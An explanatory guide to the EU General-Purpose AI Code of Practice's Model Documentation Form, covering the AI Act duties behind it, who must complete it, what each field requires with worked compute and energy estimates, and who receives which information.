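# The Model Documentation Form of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

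## What the form is and who completes it

The Model Documentation Form is a template that the provider of a general-purpose AI model fills in to record the facts about the model that EU law requires it to document. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The form has fields for the model's name and release dates, its architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, the training process and its data, and the computation and energy used in training. Tick-boxes beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises model providers), the member states' regulators, or the companies that build on the model. The form comes at the end of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose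 AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), one of three chapters of a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

The law behind the form is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Much of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool for sorting job applications. Many such products now run on a model that someone else trained. The company selling the product, which the Code calls a downstream provider, has its own legal duties and can hardly meet them without knowing something about the model. A regulator inspecting the product needs the same information. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to document the model, because the provider is usually the only party with the facts.

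### Two duties and two lists

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, contains both duties. Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national competent authorities on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also draw up information for downstream providers and make it available to them, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations under the Act.

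*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists those for downstream providers. The two lists overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Annex XI, Section 1 (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
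| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Technical means of building the model into a system | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software; software versions | No | Yes |
| Type, provenance and curation of data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and scope of data, how the provider obtained it, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | No |
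| Design choices and training process | Yes | No |
| Computation, training time, energy | Yes | No |

The form combines the two lists in one document and uses tick-boxes to show which readers each item is for. The authorities' list, in Annex XI, applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", a qualifier that Annex XII lacks. The Commission can amend both annexes by delegated act as technology develops, and the form would presumably then have to change too.

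The form omits two sets of information that the law requires. The first is Section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class. It covers evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing and a description of the system architecture, which the Code addresses in Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security Chapter. The second is evaluation results for all other models. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider, whatever its model's risk class, to document "the results of its evaluation", but neither Section 1 of Annex XI nor the form includes this item. A provider that fills in every field will therefore have recorded no test results, and nothing else in the Transparency Chapter calls for recording them in advance. It is unclear whether the AI Office will treat this as a shortfall, though the chapter's stated objectives note that adherence to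 the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Who wrote it

Independent experts drafted the Code in working groups, with companies and other interested parties taking part. Working Group 1 drafted the Transparency Chapter, which lists Nuria Oliver as the group's co-chair and Rishi Bommasani as its vice-chair. The form first appeared in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). Oliver and Bommasani introduced it there as a way to gather the necessary information in one place.

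The draft form was somewhat more demanding, ending with extra questions for models with systemic risk that the final version drops. In the draft, signatories (providers that have signed the Code) also promised to prepare a document with a set title containing everything on the form. In the final text, they promise to have documented at least all the information the form refers to, and they "may choose" to complete the form itself. A signatory can therefore keep its records in another layout if every item is there.

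### Whether the model is in scope

A provider first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, provide one as part of an indicative criterion. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

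The reasoning is that training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both. A recital of the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large amount of data.

A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. It generates text and passes the threshold, but it does only one narrow task. A smaller model would fall inside the definition if it turned out to be competent at many distinct tasks. The guidelines are not law, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider whose model is above the threshold but who considers itself exempt should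 therefore have its argument ready.

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or for free. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. If A uploads its own model to a repository that C hosts, A is still the provider. A can be based inside or outside the EU. Releasing a model through an application programming interface (API), a download, a chatbot or a phone app counts as placing it on the market. So does using it only internally, if it is used in a process that is essential to a service for others.

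A company may have to document a model it did not train. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and a second company builds the model into a product and sells the product there anyway, the European Commission regards the second company as the model's provider.

### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of certain open models from both documentation duties, so they do not need to complete the form. For the exemption to apply, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, including the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and usage.

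The European Commission reads these conditions strictly. A licence fails if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once monthly users exceed a set number. Proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, makes users buy support to get access, or offers the model only through a website that carries paid advertising. The same applies if it requires users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it processes the data strictly for security. Optional paid extras are allowed as long as the model remains freely usable without them.

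The provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the full documentation duties even if the model's licence is fully open. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The exemption is also narrower than its name suggests. Every open-source provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, since releasing a model's weights need not reveal much about its data. To qualify, providers must also publish usage information that covers inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the means of integration, so part of what the form would have contained is public anyway.

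### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers in their own right. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a provider when its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

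For example, if training the original model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Often the modifier will not know the original figure or be able to estimate it. The European Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. The Commission calls the test primarily forward-looking and concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels, so most companies that fine-tune a model do not have to complete the form for now.

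A modifier that crosses the threshold documents only its changes, including any new training data. It names the model it started from on the form. If that model was one with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties for such models, starting with notifying the Commission.

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider updates the existing documentation.

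### Signatories and everyone else

The duties in Article 53 apply to every provider that is not exempt. Signing the Code affects only how a provider shows that it has met them. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025, and is not on the list.

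For signatories, the European Commission intends to focus on checking that they follow the Code, and it may count adherence in their favour when setting a fine. Providers that have not signed must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the Code's, and warns that these providers may face more requests for information.

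For documentation, such a gap analysis would have to cover each item on the form. A company in xAI's position would probably record much the same facts as a signatory, plus additional justification. This seems to save little paperwork, but the company may still prefer it, for instance because it objects to another commitment in the chapter.

Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised European standard is published. Complying with such a standard will give them a legal presumption of conformity, which complying with the Code does not.

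### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a provider releasing a new model on or after that date needed its documentation ready at release. The European Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

That period ended on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the powers the Commission gained that day, which include demanding documents and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers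 in the EU, infers from these requests that the office expects providers to have drafted their documentation already.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this later date to these models throughout their lifecycle, so an update by the original provider should not bring the deadline forward.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but the rules described here seem unaffected. The consolidated text of Article 53 shows no amendment. The definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" are also unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas'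 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also describes a clarified grace period in Article 111(2). The deadline for older models, in Article 111(3), appears to be the same.

The change most closely related to the form is about who supervises AI systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model.

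### Updates and old versions

After a model's release, Measure 1.1 of the Transparency Chapter requires signatories to update the documentation whenever the information in it changes in a relevant way, including when they release a new version of the same model. The form has a date and a version number at the top for this purpose. Signatories must also keep earlier versions until ten years after they placed the model on the market.

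Those ten years run from the model's release, whereas in the third draft they ran from its withdrawal from the market. For a model released in March 2026 and withdrawn in March 2030, the draft would have required the provider to keep old versions of the documentation until 2040, but the final text lets it delete them in 2036. The final rule is easier to apply because the release date is known from the start and already appears on the form. However, if a provider revises the documentation nine years after release, it has to keep the replaced version for only one more year, even if the model is still on sale.

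## What to enter in each field

The European Commission offers the *Model Documentation Form* on its website as a Word file. Most answers are ticks, dates, links, single figures or short descriptions, for which the recommended lengths range from 20 to 400 words. The provider enters several figures twice, once precisely and once rounded or as a range, because not every recipient gets the precise figure. This section uses the example of an invented language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

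### General information

The provider enters its legal name, the model's unique identifier and the names of all public versions the form covers. It then enters the dates of the model's first release anywhere and its release on the EU market.

In the authenticity field, the provider enters evidence, if available, that a given copy or service is the model described. For a downloadable model, this can be a secure hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. For a model offered only as a service, it can be the service's web address.

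If the provider made the model by modifying or fine-tuning general-purpose models already on the market, it lists them under "model dependencies". Otherwise it writes "N/A". A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs seems to fall outside this field, since nobody modified the other model. The provider would report those outputs under data instead.

### Model properties

The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words, enough to name the type and little else. For the invented model, the provider could write: "Dense decoder-only transformer with 80 layers; takes text as input and generates text one token at a time." A transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and "dense" means the model uses all its parameters to process each token.

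The next field, with a recommended length of 100 words, is for the key design specifications and the reasons and assumptions behind them. For example, the provider might state the maximum input length and explain that it chose a memory-saving design because it expected customers to submit long documents. The provider only has to give a "general description" that offers "basic insight". Such an answer would tell a regulator the main trade-offs without giving a competitor enough detail to rebuild the model.

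For inputs and outputs, the provider ticks text, images, audio or video, or names another type. It also enters a maximum size for each, or "N/A" if it has not defined one. The form does not prescribe a unit, so providers may use different ones, such as tokens or megabytes.

The provider gives the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, here 7.0 × 10^10, and ticks one of eight size bands, here 50 to 100 billion. The form has no field for active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so running it can take much less computation than the total suggests. A provider that wants readers to know the active count has to give it in the design specifications.

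### Distribution and licences

The provider lists the channels through which it has made the model available in the EU, such as a subscription, an API, an app or an open repository. For each channel, it gives the level of access and a link if one exists. "Weights-level access" means users can obtain the model's parameters, and "black-box access" means they can only send inputs and receive outputs. A separate list covers the channels open to downstream providers. If the public can use a model in a chatbot app but no other company can build on it, the app would appear only on the first list.

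The licence field has three parts. The provider first links to the licence or states that there is none. If it gives no link, it must give the AI Office a copy on formal request.

The provider then describes the type of licence. The form distinguishes free and open-source licences, less permissive ones that restrict some uses, and proprietary ones that limit use, modification and distribution. If the model has no licence, the provider instead describes how customers get access, for example through terms of service. Fully open licences will probably be rare on completed forms, because most providers that use them are exempt.

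The last part lists additional assets that the provider makes available, such as training data or the code for processing data, training, running or evaluating the model. For each, the provider explains how to get it and which licence applies. This is useful because the licence on a model's weights may not cover anything else. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model offers the weights under its own restrictive licence, publishes the code for running the model under a standard open-source licence, and keeps its data and training code private. It lists only the running code here, so a downstream provider can infer that it can't inspect the data or repeat the training.

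### Use

The provider links to its acceptable use policy, attaches a copy, or states that it has none. It then describes, in about 200 words, either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits beyond what the law forbids. This description has to match its instructions, terms and sales material. If neither description is compatible with the licence, the provider can enter "N/A". The provider also describes either the kinds of AI system into which others can build the model or the kinds into which they should not, with a recommended limit of 300 words.

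The choice affects how much a reader learns. Suppose a company wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants. If the model's provider lists translation, drafting and programming as intended uses, the company does not know whether recruitment is acceptable. A list of prohibited uses would settle that question but not show what the provider designed the model to do well. The Act's annexes mention only intended tasks and suitable systems, so the option to list prohibitions instead is more lenient than their wording.

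Three fields of about 100 words each cover the technical means of integration, the required hardware and the required software. For a model available only through an API, the provider enters "N/A" for hardware. For a downloadable version of the invented model, the provider could calculate the minimum hardware needed. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, so a user needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

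### Training process

The provider has about 400 words to describe the stages of training, the techniques, the main choices and assumptions, and what it designed the model to optimise for. The form includes a sample answer in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on human preferences. The sample gives the optimisation method and the number of passes over the data. But it is under 80 words and would describe many chatbots, so a provider could follow it closely and reveal very little.

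The provider has a further 200 words to explain how and why it made its key choices. The invented model has about 214 training tokens per parameter. Its provider might explain that a larger model trained on less text could have performed better with the same training computation, but would have cost more to run for every user.

### Data

This block covers the data used for training, validation (checks during development) and testing (checks at the end). The provider ticks the types of data and then the sources, with six boxes for sources and a space for anything else. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which providers use for the separate summary they must publish, defines the six sources.

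| Source | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | Collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free | Pages that the provider crawled itself |
| Private datasets from third parties | Data licensed from rightsholders; private databases and data from intermediaries | Synthetic data that a contractor made for the provider |
| Web crawling | Online material that the provider, or someone acting for it, collected | Ready-made crawls that a third party published |
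| User data | Data from all the provider's services, including email, social media and chats with its models | Data that users licensed commercially; customers' data for fine-tuning a model for specific purposes |
| Non-public synthetic data | Another AI model's outputs, used directly for training | Public synthetic datasets; use of AI to clean or enrich data |
| Other means | Offline sources, material the provider digitised, labels and feedback from people it hired | Anything that fits another category |

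The category for a web page depends on who collected it. A page that the provider's own crawler fetched belongs under web crawling, but one from a snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, belongs under publicly available datasets. A provider that leaves the web crawling box empty may therefore still have trained its model mostly on web pages.

The ticks also don't show what share of the data came from each source. If 14.9 trillion of the invented model's tokens came from crawling and 0.1 trillion from licensed books, its provider would tick the same two boxes as a provider that used equal amounts of each.

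#### How the provider obtained the data

In about 300 words, the provider describes how it obtained, selected and annotated the data, and which models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. For data from third parties, it also explains how it acquired the rights, unless the public training summary already covers this. These details usually have to go on the form because, for datasets licensed from rightsholders, the summary template requires only a statement that such licences exist and the types of content they cover.

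This instruction about rights does not apply to pages the provider crawled itself. The public summary covers those in a separate section on how the provider respected website owners' opt-outs from data mining.

The provider also gives the number of data points for training, validation and testing, and defines the unit, such as tokens, documents, images or hours of video. For the invented model, the precise training figure is 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and the rounded figure is 2 × 10^13.

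The provider then writes two short descriptions. The first, about 200 words long, covers the data's scope, such as its subjects, regions and languages. The second, about 300 words long, covers how the provider turned raw data into training data. This includes cleaning, such as removing advertisements, and augmentation, such as translating text into another language and back to create variants.

#### Unsuitable sources and bias

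The provider has up to about 400 words to describe any methods for detecting data sources that are unsuitable given the model's intended uses. The form mentions illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose processing would be unlawful. The template for the public summary gives blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples of measures against illegal content.

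A useful answer would cover when each check ran, what it was meant to detect, and what happened to flagged material. The provider could explain that it blocked a list of websites before crawling, compared images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and then ran a classifier over the remaining text. However, the instructions do not require a provider to state how much it removed or how much its checks probably missed, so a strict filter and a lax one can have the same description. The words "if any" also let a provider answer that it used no such methods.

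The bias field also includes the words "if any", and its recommended length is 200 words. Its heading refers to measures to detect identifiable biases, but the instruction below it is to describe methods that "address" their prevalence, so it would be safest to cover both. The provider of the invented model could report that it measured the share of each language and dialect in its data, found some scarce, and sampled those more heavily. The field covers only steps taken while acquiring or processing data. If the provider reduced stereotyping by training the finished model on human feedback, that belongs under the training process. The form has no place for test results showing whether either step worked.

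### Computation and energy

The last two blocks are mostly figures. A provider can calculate the main ones from a few facts about the model and its hardware.

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens:

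6 × (7.0 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The European Commission gives this formula for some large dense language models in the annex to its guidelines on scope. The formula omits the computation that grows with the length of the input, so its result is too low for a model trained mainly on very long documents. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider should count only the parameters that each token passes through.

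The annex also has a formula based on hardware, in which computation equals the number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × the share of that peak achieved. Turned around, it gives the training time. Suppose the provider used 4,096 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieved 40% of the peak:

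6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (4,096 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 45 days

Multiplying 45 days by 4,096 chips gives about 1.8 × 10^5 chip-days. For energy, assume that the whole site draws 1.2 kilowatts per chip. An H100 accounts for up to 0.7 of that, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling:

4,096 × 1.2 kW × 45 days × 24 hours ≈ 5.3 × 10^6 kWh, or 5.3 × 10^3 MWh

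The remaining figure is for inference, which means running the finished model. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Generating 100,000 tokens takes 2 × (7.0 × 10^10) × 10^5 = 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP.

| Field | Precise entry | Rounded entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 days; 1.8 × 10^5 H100 days | 1–3 months |
| Training computation | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
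| Training energy | 5.3 × 10^3 MWh | None |
| Inference computation | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per 100,000 tokens | None |

The provider must also state which period the training time covers. The rounded entry for computation is an order of magnitude, but the form does not specify how to round it. The invented model's 6.3 × 10^24 becomes 10^24 if the provider drops the 6.3, or 10^25 if the provider rounds to the nearest power of ten. Because 10^25 is the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, the provider would do better to enter 10^24.

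### Where the figures stop being comparable

Each of these amounts has a field next to it where the provider describes its method. The guidelines offer some help with computation, although the European Commission wrote them to determine which models cross the legal thresholds, not for completing the form.

Training compute has two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, it is the computation that directly contributed to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has it, the provider counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes generating non-public synthetic data, even data the provider discarded. The provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of any larger model whose outputs it used, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers.

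Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the true value were 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider could report anything from about 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.0 × 10^24. In its examples, the Commission assumes that chips achieve 50% of their peak speed. On that assumption, the invented model's 45 days of chip use would give 7.9 × 10^24, a quarter more than the formula based on parameters gives. Both answers are acceptable, though neither is precise enough to justify the two significant figures on the form.

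The number of data points is not a reliable check on the amount of computation, because one image or language model may read each item once and another many times. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters went through 61 billion training tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The data size to enter in the form is 61 billion tokens, but the amount of computation depends on the 10 trillion.

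There is no comparable guidance on what to include in the energy figure. If the provider of the invented model counted only the chips, at 0.7 kilowatts each, it would report about 3.1 × 10^3 MWh instead of 5.3 × 10^3 MWh. A reader can tell what was counted only if the provider says so in the description of its method, which has a recommended length of 100 words.

Inference is even harder to compare, because the provider reports computation rather than energy. Oliver and Bommasani explain in a footnote to the form that energy use during inference depends on more than the model, so the field covers only what depends on the model alone. For example, generating the 100,000 tokens at 40% of peak speed takes about 35 chip-seconds, or 0.012 kWh at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At 4% of peak, which is possible when a service handles few requests at once, the same work takes ten times as long and, at the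 same power, uses ten times the energy.

The provider also chooses the task. A figure for 1,000 tokens would be a hundred times smaller than one for 100,000, so a reader has to convert both to FLOP per token to compare them. FLOP per token still doesn't show how many tokens a model uses. A 500-token answer from the invented model takes 7.0 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 21 times as much. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) presents evidence that reasoning models and AI web search have a much higher environmental impact than earlier generations of AI, and calls for mandatory disclosure of each model's consumption during inference.

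### The missing measurement rules

Article 53(5) of the Act lets the European Commission use a delegated act to set methods for measuring computation and energy, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, providers choose their own methods. At an online event in November 2024, officials said they would put a method into a delegated act once they had one (Euronews, 2024).

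As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that lists energy reporting among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption during the year. Work on a method continued in spring 2026, when the Commission consulted on how to measure energy use in both training and inference for a study meant to inform a measurement framework, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also mentions a request for a technical standard on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

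A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, but it must state what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this exemption violates the Act to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). According to the Ombudsman, he had first contacted the Commission, which answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it in October. Its announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), contains encouragement for the Commission but no binding order.

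A provider should rarely need the exemption. If its energy use is unknown, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources used, and a provider that rents chips normally knows how many it rented and for how long. If its cloud supplier will not disclose the power used for cooling, the provider can assume a typical value and say so, as in the example above. "N/A" would be easier to defend if the supplier charges for a finished training run and does not reveal which chips it used.

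## Who receives which information, and when

The blank *Model Documentation Form* already marks each field's recipients with crosses, so the provider does not choose who receives what. The form lists the same recipients for inputs and outputs because Annexes XI and XII treat them alike.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
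| Model name and versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dates of first release and EU release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Precise | Range | Range |
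| All distribution channels in the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Channels open to downstream providers | No | No | Yes |
| Link to the licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of licence | No | No | Yes |
| Additional assets and their licences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable or unsuitable AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
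| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |
| Required hardware | No | No | Yes |
| Required software | No | No | Yes |
| Training stages and techniques | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of data points | Precise | Rounded | No |
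| Scope and main characteristics of the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Precise | Range | No |
| Training computation | Precise | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training energy | Precise | Precise | No |
| Inference computation | Precise | Precise | No |
| Methods for measuring computation and energy | Yes | Yes | No |

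Downstream providers get the information they need to choose a model and connect it to their own software. Suppose a company wants to build a customer service assistant for Estonian speakers on the invented 70-billion-parameter model. The company learns what inputs and outputs the model supports, its intended uses, what hardware it needs, where the training data came from and how the data was cleaned. It does not learn which languages the data covers, because that falls under the data's scope, which only authorities receive. The company would have to test the model in Estonian or ask the model's provider.

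The crosses do not follow the Act's two lists exactly. Annex XI lists the technical means of integration for authorities, but the form marks that field only for downstream providers. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the number of parameters and the licence, but the form gives them a size range and a type of licence. The first difference matters little, since the AI Office can ask for anything else it needs. The second could matter to a company that wants the exact number of parameters, and the AI Office has not yet said publicly whether a range is enough.

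### How precision falls

For the invented model, the AI Office receives a parameter count of 7.0 × 10^10, a training data size of 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, training computation of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a training time of 45 days and 1.8 × 10^5 H100 days. A national authority receives a parameter range of "50B–100B", a training data size of 2 × 10^13 tokens, training computation of 10^24 FLOP, and a training time of between one and three months. Of these figures, downstream providers receive only the parameter range.

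For a dense model, a national authority can undo some of this rounding. The inference figure goes to both authorities at two significant figures, together with the task behind it. If the authority reads that generating 100,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, it can divide by the tokens and by the two operations per parameter:

1.4 × 10^16 ÷ (10^5 × 2) = 7.0 × 10^10 parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the same calculation gives roughly the number of parameters active for each token, a figure the form does not directly require. Both authorities also receive the descriptions of method. A provider that wants to keep its precise figures from national authorities should therefore give its formula in those descriptions without the input values.

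Downstream providers cannot work out how much computation was used to train the model, which can disadvantage a company that fine-tunes it. Under the one-third test, the company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 64 times lower. The company could argue that it needs the figure to know its own obligations, but the Code does not make clear whether the model's provider must then supply it.

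### What changed after the draft

In the European Commission's March 2025 draft, the token count, training time and training computation had only one version each, at the precision now meant for the AI Office. Any authority entitled to one of them would have received that precise figure. The final form added the less precise versions for national authorities. It kept energy use at two significant figures, and the parameter count already had both a precise version and a range.

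Other edits reduced what recipients learn. Under the draft, providers had to attach or link to the documentation of each model they had built on, or state that it was inaccessible. In the final form, they give only the models' names and versions. The draft also required them to state which products and services any user data came from, and to list every distribution channel they knew of. The final form has one list of distribution methods used in the EU, for authorities, and another of the methods available to downstream providers.

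The final Code sets a 14-day limit for answering further questions from downstream providers, replacing the draft's phrase "in a timely manner".

### Delivery to downstream providers

Measure 1.2 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories, when they release a model, to publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request information, normally on the signatory's website. The measure also requires signatories to give downstream providers the latest version of all information marked for them.

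According to the form's introduction, providers should make this information available "proactively", which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to give a contact address for requesting it. A provider could do both by putting the answers meant for downstream providers in its developer documentation and keeping the address for further questions. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, directs those who want model documentation to an online reporting form that also takes copyright complaints. If customers can get the documentation only this way, OpenAI is relying on a looser reading of "proactively".

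A downstream provider can ask for more than the form contains if it needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. If the company building the Estonian assistant wrote on 1 December to ask about language coverage, the signatory would have to answer within a reasonable time and by 15 December at the latest, except in exceptional circumstances. The signatory may still protect its trade secrets, so it could describe the Estonian data in general terms without listing the sources.

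If the provider refuses, the company can complain under Article 89(2) of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) includes a template. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A small company that depends on the model may hesitate to complain, even though the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially.

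Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check their records for quality and integrity, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended changes. It encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but names none. Since several answers exist in both precise and rounded versions, a sensible minimum would be to derive the rounded figures from the precise ones at every update, so that the two stay consistent. The draft form had a button for generating a copy with only the answers meant for downstream providers. The final Word file appears to lack this button, so signatories have to make that copy themselves.

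### Requests from authorities

Authorities receive information only when the AI Office requests it. The office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and national authorities request information through it. For example, if a German regulator is examining a recruitment tool that one company built on another company's model, the regulator asks the AI Office, which requests the relevant items from the model's provider. The Code gives this situation, a high-risk system built on someone else's model, as the main reason for such requests. Their legal basis is Article 75(3) of the Act.

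The AI Office requests information for its own purposes under Article 91 of the AI Act, which gives this power to the European Commission. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientific experts can also prompt a request. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

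The form's introduction says the authority will request only items "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. Article 91 of the AI Act has no such wording. It lets the Commission request the documentation, or any additional information necessary to assess compliance, and the necessity test seems to apply only to the additional information. A provider asked for the whole form could cite the Code to object, but would have a weaker argument under the Act.

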